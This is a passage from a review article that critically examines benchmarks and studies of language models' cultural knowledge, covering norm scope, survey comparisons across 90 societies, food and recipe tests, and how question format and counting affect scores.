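That habit differs from the skill that Rao and colleagues tested. A model can know what ancestor worship means in Vietnam and still write the critique a user requests. People disagree about how far models should go along with users in such cases. The weak link between knowledge and respect is therefore only indirect evidence about whether models can apply a custom when, say, advising a guest. The models are also small and old by current standards. The two larger Qwen2.5 models had higher respect scores and similarly weak correlations within each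 country.

### Whether a norm is local or universal

To apply a norm correctly, a model also has to know who is expected to follow it. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,348 local norms from 49 countries and 975 that they consider universal. The local norms include not sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and the universal ones include not torturing anyone. At least two of three reviewers had to agree on each label.

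They tested 21 models in several ways. In the simplest test, the model labels a norm as universal or local. In another, it is asked whether a false statement about a norm is accurate. The statement may present a universal norm as one country's custom, a local custom as a rule for everyone, or a custom as belonging to another country in the same region. GPT-5.5 wrote these statements and judged the replies. A reply fails if it accepts the error or adds a new one.

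| Model | Labels universal norms local | Labels local norms universal | Fails: universal norm presented as local | Fails: local norm presented as universal | Fails: custom assigned to a nearby country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 6% | 48% | 5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 4% | 52% | 4% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14% | 4% | 74% | 8% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% | 3% | 74% | 10% | 60% |
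| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 3% | 65% | 9% | 57% |

The models are good at identifying customs as local. No model classified more than 8% of the local norms as universal, and most detected when a statement presented a local norm as a rule for everybody. They are much worse at identifying which country a custom belongs to. The best models failed on about half of the statements that wrongly attributed a custom to a nearby country.

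Some of those failures may not be mistakes. Neighbouring countries share many customs, so a statement that moves a custom from one to the other can still be true. Similarly, for universal norms, a model can reasonably call it accurate that people in a certain country condemn torture, even if the wording suggests that other countries don't. Liang and colleagues call all failed replies "harmful", which is too strong for cases like these. Two judge models from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.5 did, but they judged the same statements, so their agreement doesn't resolve this problem.

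GPT-4.1's 70% in the first column may also partly reflect two different definitions of "universal". Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds everybody, and took some of theirs from human rights treaties, but the prompt describes it as one that applies broadly across most human societies. A model that classifies norms by how people actually behave could label a treaty right local because many societies ignore it.

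In a further test, the models classified each norm as specific or not specific to each of four countries separately. They almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but they linked between 3% and 33% of the local norms to at least one wrong country. Liang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual error. The reversal is partly due to a change in counting, because the first test counts a custom as overextended when a model calls it universal, while this one does so when a model links it to even one extra country.

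Llama 4 Maverick was about twice as likely to accept a wrong country that neighboured the right one as to accept a given distant country. It accepted the one neighbouring country on the list for 25% of local norms, and at least one of the two distant countries for 21%. The model may associate a custom with roughly the right part of the world but not with one country, though some of the neighbours may really share the custom.

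Labelling norms correctly didn't predict how models handled the false statements. Across the 21 models, the correlation between labelling accuracy and the overall failure rate was 0.09. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide (about −0.36 to 0.50), so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Six Llama and Mistral models that labelled norms almost perfectly all failed on 40 to 42% of the statements. However, these six have nearly identical scores on every test despite coming from different developers and differing greatly in size, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations until someone explains the similarity.

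### Models against surveys in 90 societies

All these benchmarks treat an act as right or wrong, and most of their norms come from written descriptions. Surveys avoid both limitations by measuring how acceptable people find an act. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combined 15 everyday behaviours with 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant.

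GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society five times. The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Let *x*(*s*, *c*) be the survey average for scenario *s* in society *c*, and let *m*(*s*, *c*) be the model's estimate.

- Accuracy within a society is the correlation between *m* and *x* over the 150 scenarios, with the society held fixed. It shows whether the model knows which acts are more accepted there.
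- Accuracy across societies is the correlation between *m* and *x* over the societies, with the scenario held fixed. It shows whether the model knows where an act is more accepted.

They averaged the first over societies and the second over scenarios:

| Model | Within a society | Across societies | Across societies, corrected for noise | Variation between societies, compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
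| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 47% |

The models predict very well which acts people find more acceptable, but only poorly which societies are more accepting of a given act. They also understate the differences between societies. The last column compares the standard deviation of each model's estimates across societies with that of the survey averages, and all four models' estimates vary less than half as much as the survey averages.

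The models understate how much places differ, but they don't avoid large differences in general. Within a society, they exaggerate how much acts differ, spreading their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people do.

### How a model can know norms and miss the country

An invented example shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose a model ignores the country and always gives the average of two countries:

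| Scenario | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Talking on a bus | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Bargaining in a restaurant | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.1 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

The model's correlation with the survey is about 0.95 in each country because laughing at parties and arguing at funerals get similar ratings in both. But the model's ratings don't reflect that bargaining is acceptable in one country and rude in the other, so it gives wrong answers about restaurants in country B despite the high correlation.

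The real models adjust their answers to the country only slightly. For an average scenario, their estimates have a standard deviation across societies of 0.25 to 0.29 points on the 5-point scale. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia. These answers weren't especially close to how Americans actually answered the survey.

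General knowledge can nevertheless take a model a long way. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the local average than the personal ratings of 82% of respondents in a typical society. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 46%. (This isn't quite a contest, because respondents gave their own opinions and didn't try to guess the average.)

A model can use the same general knowledge to answer benchmark items whose wrong options are rude almost everywhere, so it can score high on these items and still have low accuracy across societies.

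### From the West to Africa

In all four models, accuracy within a society is higher for the West (Europe, Israel, North America, Australia, New Zealand and a few territories) than for Africa. Latin America scores about as well as the West, and Asia scores between the West and Africa. Eriksson and colleagues also measured how well models reproduce what is distinctive about a society. For each act, they took the difference between a society's rating and the average over all societies, and calculated how much of that difference shows up in the model's estimates. A value of 1 would mean that the full difference shows up.

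| Model | Within a society: West | Asia | Africa | Distinctive part: West | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

On this second measure, the models do no worse for Africa than for the West, and they do best for Asia. They capture little of what is special about any region. They may score higher on Western norms within societies because those norms are closer to the general pattern that the models apply everywhere.

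The models make smaller errors for more developed societies, but those societies also tend to have less unusual norms and bigger differences between acceptable and unacceptable acts. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two properties, most or all of the link between development and error size disappeared. The adjustment can't fully separate the effects, because development is closely related to the size of those differences.

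### Checks on the survey comparison

On average, 70% of a society's survey respondents were students, and the samples don't represent whole populations. A difference between students and the general public doesn't seem to explain the models' low accuracy, though. When GPT-5 estimated the ratings of university students specifically, its accuracy across societies was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 it got with the general question. Random error in the survey doesn't explain the low accuracy either, since a perfect model would have scored about 0.90.

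Language explains some of the problem. In 16 societies, the researchers repeated part of the test in a language used for the local survey. Accuracy across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' estimates varied more between countries, though not always in the right direction. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between them in either English or Arabic. So a model may change its answers because the language has changed, even if it has no better information about the country.

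These results do not show whether the models lack the local knowledge or have it and fail to use it, and Eriksson and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Testing the models with real norms stated in the prompt, as Rao and colleagues did, could help distinguish between them.

### Kissing and talking

Accuracy across societies depends heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's averages are highest for kissing on the mouth (0.62) and flirting (0.58), and lowest for bargaining (0.12) and talking (0.07). The order is very similar across the four models, so it isn't specific to one developer.

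Models are most accurate on behaviours that people tend to call vulgar. This holds after controlling for how much societies differ on each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the share of objections that were about inconsiderate behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few mention where it is odd to chat on a bus. Because there are only 15 behaviours, the pattern depends a good deal on kissing, flirting and swearing.

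All 15 would count as social customs in a cultural benchmark, so a model's customs score could depend heavily on how many items are about public affection rather than ordinary conversation.

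## Free writing and recommendations

Question scores don't measure which topics a model brings up when somebody asks it to describe Indonesia or suggest a breakfast, because each test question already supplies the topic. A model could pass every test on Indonesian customs and still fill its descriptions of the country with temples and fried rice.

Requests for free writing or recommendations rarely have one right answer, so most studies of them measure how often something comes up or how similar the answers for two countries are. A low score means that the model differs from some standard of comparison, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Food is the most common topic in these studies. Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Anthropology of Food*, point out that it shapes identity, memory and social norms. Recipes and ingredients are also easy to collect and compare.

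### What residents and models mention

MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, compared what residents of nine countries consider important in their culture with what models write about the same countries. The residents' views come from a global survey that asked, with no list to choose from, which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets. These are eight of them, as shares of all the labels a country received:

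| Facet | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | Japan, 55.6% | Brazil, 31.7% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | Indonesia, 21.3% | Italy, 6.6% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | France, 14.3% | India, 1.4% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | Brazil, 11.6% | Mexico, 2.0% |
| Communication | 6.2% | South Korea, 13.7% | India, 0.6% |
| Performance and art | 5.9% | Italy, 12.1% | Japan, 2.2% |
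| Religious rituals | 3.4% | India, 9.9% | South Korea, 0.8% |
| Fashion and style | 1.5% | Indonesia, 6.2% | Brazil, 0% |

Architecture comes first in every country. Typical answers are the Colosseum, the Borobudur temple and the 63 Building in Seoul. This may be partly because artifacts come first in the question, and the labelling may also have contributed. Under the published instructions, Gemini had to choose the one category that best fits a whole answer, although the printed examples have up to four labels. If Gemini often chose only one, an answer that lists temples, a festival and visits to graves could count as architecture alone. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and found 97% of the labels correct, but that figure doesn't account for missing labels.

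Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then each wrote 425 answers about every country, five for each of 85 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted which facets each answer mentioned, and the researchers calculated each facet's share of the mentions. The models spread their mentions almost evenly across the 11 facets. A perfectly even spread would give each about 9%, which is far below the residents' share for architecture, somewhat below it for customs, and above it for the other nine. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues chart the errors by facet but don't give the figures. They single out performance and art, cuisine, and values as facets that the models weigh badly. They also say the models over-represent all the facets about equally, which can't be literally true because both sets of shares add up to 100%.

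The method makes it nearly impossible for a model to match the residents on architecture. An answer counts only once towards a facet, however much of it is about that facet. If the average answer mentions *k* facets, then

largest possible share of any facet = 1/*k*

Architecture could reach 45% only if the average answer mentioned at most 2.2 facets. A description of several paragraphs will usually mention more, and with eight facets architecture can reach at most 12.5%. The prompts also encourage breadth. Only one of the five basic prompts mentions culture, and another asks for everything the model knows about the country. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that people and models got different questions, and say they wanted requests like those of real users.

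They also found that the three models' errors are almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97, and conclude that switching to another model would hardly help. The even spread can produce that figure by itself. An error here is a model's share minus the residents' share, and the residents' shares are the same for all three models. Across the facets, those shares have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Suppose that two models each stray from an even spread by about 2 points per facet, in ways that have nothing to do with each other. Their errors would still have a correlation of

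12²/(12² + 2²) = 0.97

The figure therefore doesn't show that the models share any bias beyond covering everything.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compare the models to tourists, who notice exotic things and miss the everyday norms that matter to residents. The survey only partly supports this. Customs come second in residents' answers, with twice the share of cuisine, but values and norms get just 7%, and residents most often name monuments, which are what tourists visit. Giving the models the survey question itself, with a one-sentence limit, would help show whether their answers differ from residents'.

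GPT-4o came closest to residents in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini came closest in the other six countries. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones could produce such a trend.

### Lists and stories in different languages

People who write to a model in Korean may expect Korean examples without asking for them. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, an early study of this, had models list holidays, songs, books and so on in ten languages. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) scores each list by how many entries fit the culture of the language, up to 10. GPT-4's scores, averaged here over the nine languages other than English, were:

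| What GPT-4 listed | In English | Average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 7 | 3.4 |
| Books | 9 | 0.8 |
| Heroes | 7 | 0.8 |
| Films | 10 | 0.3 |
| Songs | 10 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 9 | 0 |

A zero for songs in French means that GPT-4 named no French songs when the prompt didn't mention France, though it may have known some. Not all the foreign entries are wrong, since a French person might also name American songs, though probably not only those. Results may be better for holidays because each country has its own calendar, while songs and films are often popular in many countries.

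Newer models still have the problem to some extent. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the models it tests are more than 10% better at giving local answers when the prompt names the culture than when only the prompt's language indicates it. It also finds that more local answers are less varied. A model that always suggests the same famous dish would do well on a test of local knowledge but give users little variety.

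*MAKIEval* (2025) applies the same approach to longer texts. Seven models write freely on six topics in 13 languages, and Wikidata is used to match different names for the same dish or other cultural item. One of its four measures, cultural consensus, is how similar the items are when the prompt language changes. The three larger models have a consensus of around 0.2, while smaller models of similar size differ considerably.

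ChatGPT's consensus on food is high between European languages and between Japanese and Korean. *MAKIEval* suggests this may be because food blogs and reviews in neighbouring countries describe local and foreign cooking in similar ways. If so, the dishes a user hears about depend partly on the language of the request, which a benchmark with fixed answers would not measure. High consensus doesn't establish good knowledge, though, because a model that mentioned only sushi for Japan in all 13 languages would have perfect consensus on Japanese food.

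### Which countries resemble one another

Another approach tests whether a model knows how cultures relate. For example, neighbouring countries often share ingredients and cooking techniques, but their currencies have very little in common. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests eight models on such patterns across 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. Its subject comes from the position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), which argues that AI systems should be aware of how practices vary and able to explain and negotiate differences, skills that are useful even when they already know a user's background.

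The article *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, describes a way to map which countries a model treats as alike. The researchers ask the model the same question about each of 170 countries and record the probability it gives to every possible answer. They then compare these probabilities for each pair of countries.

Two numbers summarise the map. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in it, and the spectral gap ratio shows how far one shared pattern dominates. Both come from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, each of which measures how much of the table one pattern accounts for. In common versions of these measures, if λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues and *p*ᵢ is the share of eigenvalue *i* in the total, then

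effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

gap ratio = (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁

An invented example with six countries shows how the two numbers work together:

| Similarity between countries (0 to 1) | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Domain of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pair | 1 | 1 | House numbers |
| 0 for every pair | 6 | 0 | Currency |
| 1 within two blocs of three, 0 between them | 2 | 0 | Religion |
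| 0.5 for every pair | 3.9 | 0.86 | Food |

Food and currency both have a high effective rank because they vary a lot from country to country. Only food also has a high gap ratio, because countries share staples such as rice and bread.

According to MBZUAI, all eight models treated food like currency, as something unique to each country. But the same article reports that GPT-2, the oldest of the eight, treated countries as alike in every domain, so the finding may apply to only seven. The researchers attribute the finding to models learning national food as separate, stereotyped labels. Some of GPT-4's answers in BLEnD fit this explanation. For example, Myung and colleagues found that it named nasi goreng, a fried rice dish, as Indonesia's most popular food made from wheat.

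The human comparison is less clear than the headline suggests. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed convenience foods with house numbers among the domains expected to vary least, and national dishes with currency among those expected to vary most. People and models therefore seem to agree on national dishes. The ranking also can't show whether countries' answers overlap, which is what separates food from currency in the table above. The idea that food should have shared structure therefore appears to rest partly on the researchers' own reasonable view of cuisine.

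The result may also depend on what counts as the same answer. Jollof rice and thieboudienne are closely related dishes, but a model that names the first as Nigeria's national dish and the second as Senegal's gives two correct answers that don't overlap. The answers would overlap if the question asked about ingredients.

Model size made little difference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best, ahead of the 70-billion one, and Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion versions scored about the same. The study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, using only English questions, so it can't show whether the large closed models of 2026 make the same mistake.

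*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) has models adapt dishes from one country to the cooking of another and compares the results with people's adaptations. Only the people's recipes vary with the cultural distance between the two countries. This fits the idea that models have a poor sense of which cuisines are close to each other, and it is some separate evidence because it comes from finished recipes rather than probabilities.

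### Ingredients and regional cuisines

Knowing what goes into dishes gives a model the information to identify related cuisines. Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, tested knowledge of ingredients with 33,600 dish entries from Wikidata, in 250 languages. The models complete sentences such as "[X] is a dish made with [Y]" by ranking every candidate ingredient. This isn't free writing, but the models don't choose from a short list either.

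The main score, mean average precision, depends on how high the listed ingredients come in the ranking. For a dish with two listed ingredients, ranked third and seventh, it is

(1/3 + 2/7)/2 = 0.31, or 31 out of 100

Llama 3, the best model, averaged 31% on 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. This isn't the share of ingredients it gets right, because Wikidata lists only about two ingredients per dish, and a model can also lose points for a correct ingredient that nobody entered. For frico, an Italian dish, Wikidata lists cheese, so an answer of mozzarella doesn't match.

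Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are strongly biased towards American food. They also scored a simple baseline that always guesses the ten most common ingredients, and subtracting it changes the picture somewhat:

| Origin of the dishes | Dishes | Llama 3 | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 21 | 45.7 | 12.6 | 33 |
| India | 132 | 37.6 | 11.6 | 26 |
| United States | 285 | 36.6 | 11.1 | 25 |
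| China | 97 | 30.4 | 8.6 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 83 | 32.2 | 18.7 | 13 |
| Italy | 215 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 11 |
| Spain | 95 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 9 |
| Russia | 27 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 1 |

American dishes score well, but so do Indian ones, and Llama 3 beats the baseline by twice as much on Chinese dishes as on Italian ones. The American lead is also smaller in newer models. The base version of BERT, a much older model, scored 20.0 on American dishes and 12.6 overall, while Llama 3 scored 36.6 and 31.0. Some of the remaining lead may come from dish names, since "macaroni and cheese" includes its ingredients in English, while "mapo tofu" includes only one.

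Naming the country in the sentence significantly improved the models' answers, as it does with lists of local things, so in both cases a model's default answer reflects only part of its knowledge.

*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers a finer distinction, between regional cuisines of one country. Vision-language models answered questions about photographs of 587 dishes and their preparation, taken from a Chinese recipe site. Leading models were right 94 to 97% of the time when matching dishes with names, ingredients or cooking methods from four options. When eight models had to pick a dish's Chinese regional cuisine, also from four options, they were right only 38 to 56% of the time.

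Zeng and colleagues call this a gap between having knowledge and applying it, and argue that the question format can't explain it because both tests have four options. But a dish's region is a different fact from its name, and people also find the region harder to identify. Five annotators averaged 61% on a sample of the regional questions and 87% on a sample of the general ones.

Their better evidence is a test with the photographs removed. Given only a dish's name, the models chose the right region more often:

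| Model | Photograph only | Name only | Implied share of dishes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% | 60% |

The last column assumes that a model does as well on dishes it recognises as it does when given the name, and guesses at random on the rest. On that assumption, failing to recognise between a fifth and two fifths of the dishes is enough to explain the gap. Adding names to the photographs raised scores by 10 to 14 points, which is consistent with this explanation. The models may be failing to identify the dishes, which is a more ordinary problem than being unable to apply cultural knowledge.

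A dish's appearance matters a good deal to how well models do. They averaged 78% on Sichuan dishes, which often have visible red chilli oil, and 19% on plainer Anhui dishes, of which there were only seven. In a small follow-up with 50 Italian dishes, four models recognised at least 92% and chose the right region for 56 to 80%.

Zeng and colleagues mention dietary recommendation as a reason such results matter, but none of their tasks involves choosing a dish for a person. A model could know the origin of every dish on a menu and still recommend pork to someone who doesn't eat it.

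### Recommending a breakfast

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* includes an experiment in which six models had to recommend recipes. Ten volunteers described their breakfasts, and GPT-4o played users based on those descriptions in 1,200 conversations with the models. A judge scored each conversation on how well the recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand the user first.

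The Llama models, which had done well on the maps of countries, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse despite being strong on older factual benchmarks. Aya-8B, a multilingual model, improved only when the researchers told it to ask about the user's background. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* concludes that its measure is better than existing ones at predicting how well a model serves people from unfamiliar cultures.

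That conclusion rests on few independent cases. The 1,200 conversations involve only ten breakfast descriptions and six models, some from the same family. With six models, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Asking good questions may also be a general conversational skill. A model that knows little about a person's country can still make a sensible suggestion by asking what they usually eat, and knowing the country well may lead a model to assume too much.

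To check the judge's scores, seven of the volunteers rated a sample of conversations without knowing which model was in each. They ranked the models much as the judge had, but MBZUAI reports that the volunteers found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on one dish. The judge's scores can therefore help rank the models, but they aren't evidence that any of them recommended a good breakfast.

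## Experiments on the form of the question

Benchmarks often build their questions differently for different facets. In XNationQA, the answer options are provinces for questions about parks and years for questions about wars. In CLIcK, most geography questions come from exams, while most society questions don't. If such differences explain the facet gaps, models should score similarly on customs and geography when the questions take the same form. Changing the form should also move scores by at least as much as changing the subject does.

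### Scores by aspect in Macaron

Macaron is well suited to studying the first effect because it covers both customs and geography, and the form of every question is known. Elsetohy and colleagues tagged each of its 100 templates with its cultural aspects and the kind of reasoning it needs, such as mathematical, causal or spatial. In each of the 20 countries, two local people split the work of filling in the templates, first in English and then in the local language. The 21 models tested include Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat.

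Averaged over the models, "Naming" is the easiest of Macaron's 22 aspects at 92.5%, followed by "Language and Communication" at 80.6%. "Objects and Units" (52.9%) and "Music and Art" (54.0%) are the hardest. "Social Customs" and "Cities and Landmarks" fall between these extremes, where most aspects average 64 to 70%.

The highest and lowest scores may reflect a few templates more than the parts of culture they cover. Naming has the same score as a single template, about which country a friend with a certain surname was probably born in, so the category seems to consist of one easy question repeated for 20 countries. The sample templates for Objects and Units and for Music and Art both require a precise fact: how many of one traditional unit make up a larger one, and which instrument has the earliest recorded history. A model could know a country's music well and still not know which of four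 instruments is the oldest.

The 100 templates cover 22 aspects, so a typical aspect may have only about five. The fifth-easiest and fifth-hardest templates are 42 points apart, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 12 points across templates if their scores follow a bell curve. Two aspects with five templates each could therefore differ by 15 points just because of which templates Elsetohy and colleagues happened to write.

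The researchers found that the order of the aspects is much the same in all the model families, and they interpret this as a stable order of difficulty. But every model answered the same templates, so a few awkward templates would also produce a stable order.

### Counting gifts and counting provinces

The individual templates say more about form than the aspects do. These are the five easiest and the five hardest, averaged over the models:

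| Easiest templates | Score | Hardest templates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country a surname probably comes from | 92.5% | How many provinces are smaller than a given one | 35.8% |
| Author associated with a region's literature | 85.7% | How many of four gifts suit a friend's wedding | 37.5% |
| Clothes to pack for a place and month | 85.4% | How many of four materials are not typical of a traditional item | 38.3% |
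| What determines a feature of a garment | 85.0% | How many holders of a political office meet a condition | 39.6% |
| Political system once practised in a region | 84.4% | How many of four foods are of a certain kind | 42.3% |

The five hardest templates all require counting, and none of the easiest do. The hardest cover geography, customs, crafts, politics and food, so counting questions can score low in almost any subject. Scores on the templates about provinces and wedding gifts differ by less than 2 points. Politics appears among both the hardest and the easiest templates, and its two scores are 45 points apart, which is more than the range across all 22 aspects.

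Elsetohy and colleagues say the scores are low because a model has to recall obscure local numbers and then calculate with them, and a mistake in either step makes the answer wrong. This explanation fits the question about provinces, which requires knowing many areas, but it fits the question about gifts less well, because that question doesn't require recalling any numbers.

A simpler explanation covers both: a count depends on several judgements at once. Suppose two of the four gifts are suitable, and a model judges each gift correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It gets the right count if it makes no mistakes, or if it wrongly rejects as many suitable gifts as it wrongly accepts unsuitable ones:

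P(right count) = 0.64² + 0.32² + 0.04² = 0.51

The three terms cover the cases with no mistakes, one mistake of each kind, and two of each kind. A model that is right about four gifts in five therefore gets only about half of the counts right, and some of those only by luck, because its mistakes cancel out.

A single counting template can noticeably lower an aspect's score. If models score 75% on four of an aspect's templates and 36% on a fifth that asks them to count, the aspect's average is 67%, which is 8 points lower than it would be without the counting template. Most aspects' scores fall within a range narrower than 8 points.

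Macaron has no matching template about which gift is suitable, so it can't show how well the models would do on the same gifts without counting. It also isn't clear how hard the counting questions are for people, because local people agreed on about nine items in ten overall, but all of the disagreement could come from nine or ten of the 100 templates. Giving every subject one counting template and one simple template would much better separate the effect of counting from the effect of the subject.

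### True and false versions of the same fact

Macaron's pairs of true and false statements show how much a model's score depends on habit. If a model's two answers were independent, the share of pairs it gets entirely right would be the square of its share of correct single statements:

| Models | Single statements | Pairs expected if independent | Pairs entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with reasoning | 78.4% | 61% | 62.1% |
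| Closed, without reasoning | 71.7% | 51% | 48.4% |
| Open-weight | 56.6% | 32% | 18.2% |

The closed models do about as well on pairs as they would if their errors on the two statements were independent. The open-weight models do far worse, scoring below the 25% expected from random guessing. They must often give the same answer to both statements, for example by calling both true. Their score of 56.6% on single statements therefore depends a good deal on this habit, and a model that tends to agree would get an inflated score on a facet with mostly true statements.

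### The same content in a harder form

Three other studies keep the content fixed and change how models have to answer. Chiu and colleagues gave CulturalBench to 29 models twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once with a separate true/false judgement for each option. Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, wrote 1,326 questions on Malaysian culture in two versions, one with ready-made combinations to choose from and one without. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models to pick an answer about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria and then explain the matter in two to four sentences.

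| Benchmark | Model | Choosing an option | Harder form | Score in the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | o1 | 89.6% | Four separate judgements, all right | 61.4% |
| MyCulture | GPT-4o | 67.9% | No ready-made combinations | 38.4% |
| CAB-Igbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | Explanation in its own words | 26.0% |
| CAB-Igbo | GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | Explanation in its own words | 2.3% |

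These drops of 28 to 85 points are larger than most gaps between facets in any benchmark, but not every drop means that the models know less than their multiple-choice scores suggest.

In CulturalBench, as in CultureForest, much of the drop comes from the scoring. A model must get all four judgements right, so if its errors are independent, 90% accuracy on single judgements gives only 66% on whole questions (0.9⁴). On the same assumption, o1's score of 61.4% implies that about 88.5% of its single judgements were right, which is close to its multiple-choice score. If its errors tend to fall on the same questions, its accuracy on single judgements is lower than 88.5%.

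The four judgements also test something slightly different from the multiple-choice question. One CulturalBench question is about how Indonesians mostly get around, with bicycles, motorcycles, cars and scooters as the options. A model given all four can compare them and choose motorcycles as the best answer. In the harder version, it is given only "cars" and must judge whether that is true, which depends on how common a form of transport must be to count. The human score of 92.4% comes from people who saw all the options together, so they did not take the harder test in the same form as the models.

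In MyCulture, GPT-4o's multiple-choice score is what it would get if it knew about 57% of the answers and guessed the rest, so luck accounts for roughly 11 of the 29 points it lost. Much of the remainder probably comes from clues in the options. One question has four statements about Malaysian food, and the options are combinations of them. A model that knows that satay doesn't come from Thailand and that traditional cakes are popular outside Sabah can eliminate every wrong combination without knowing anything about the other two statements. When Hew and colleagues remove the combinations, the model has to judge all four statements.

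All 14 models lost between 17 and 43 points this way. Customs are one of the six facets in MyCulture, but Hew and colleagues don't report scores by facet, so it is unclear whether scores fell more on customs than on food or clothing. They also tested the effect of requiring answers in a fixed data format, which has nothing to do with culture. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 37.2% to 2.9% because it didn't follow the format, while the score of MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

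The drop in CAB-Igbo is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The multiple-choice version seems to be very easy in English, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0%. One wrong option for a proverb about sharing within the extended family is that resources must be divided equally "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a model can reject without knowing the proverb. The other version tests knowledge of the custom much better because a model has to supply the meaning itself, such as that of a kola nut that breaks into five parts. However, a single native speaker graded all the explanations and marked 93% of the English ones primarily as hallucinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a far more lenient judge. Uzor and colleagues treat the human grades as the standard but acknowledge that a second person should check them.

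The multiple-choice scores also contain an error unrelated to knowledge. GPT-OSS 20B gave no answer to 61% of the questions because its reasoning reached the length limit, and these missing answers counted as wrong. It was right on 97% of the questions it did answer.

Changing the form of the question affects the gaps between facets only if it affects some facets more than others, and none of the three studies reports facet scores in both forms. CulturalBench does give regional results for both. With ordinary multiple-choice questions, 22 of the 29 models did better on southern Europe than on North America. With four judgements per question, Chiu and colleagues name North America, northern Europe and South Asia as the regions where models do best. This suggests that form can change the order of groups as well as the overall level, though chance could have contributed, since there are only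 about 50 to 80 questions each on North America and southern Europe.

### Questions with several right answers

Some cultural questions have more than one right answer. For instance, Chinese people usually eat with chopsticks but also use spoons. For each question, Chiu and colleagues let five local people select more than one option, and kept as right answers the options that at least four of them chose. This left 1,554 questions with one right answer and 142 with several.

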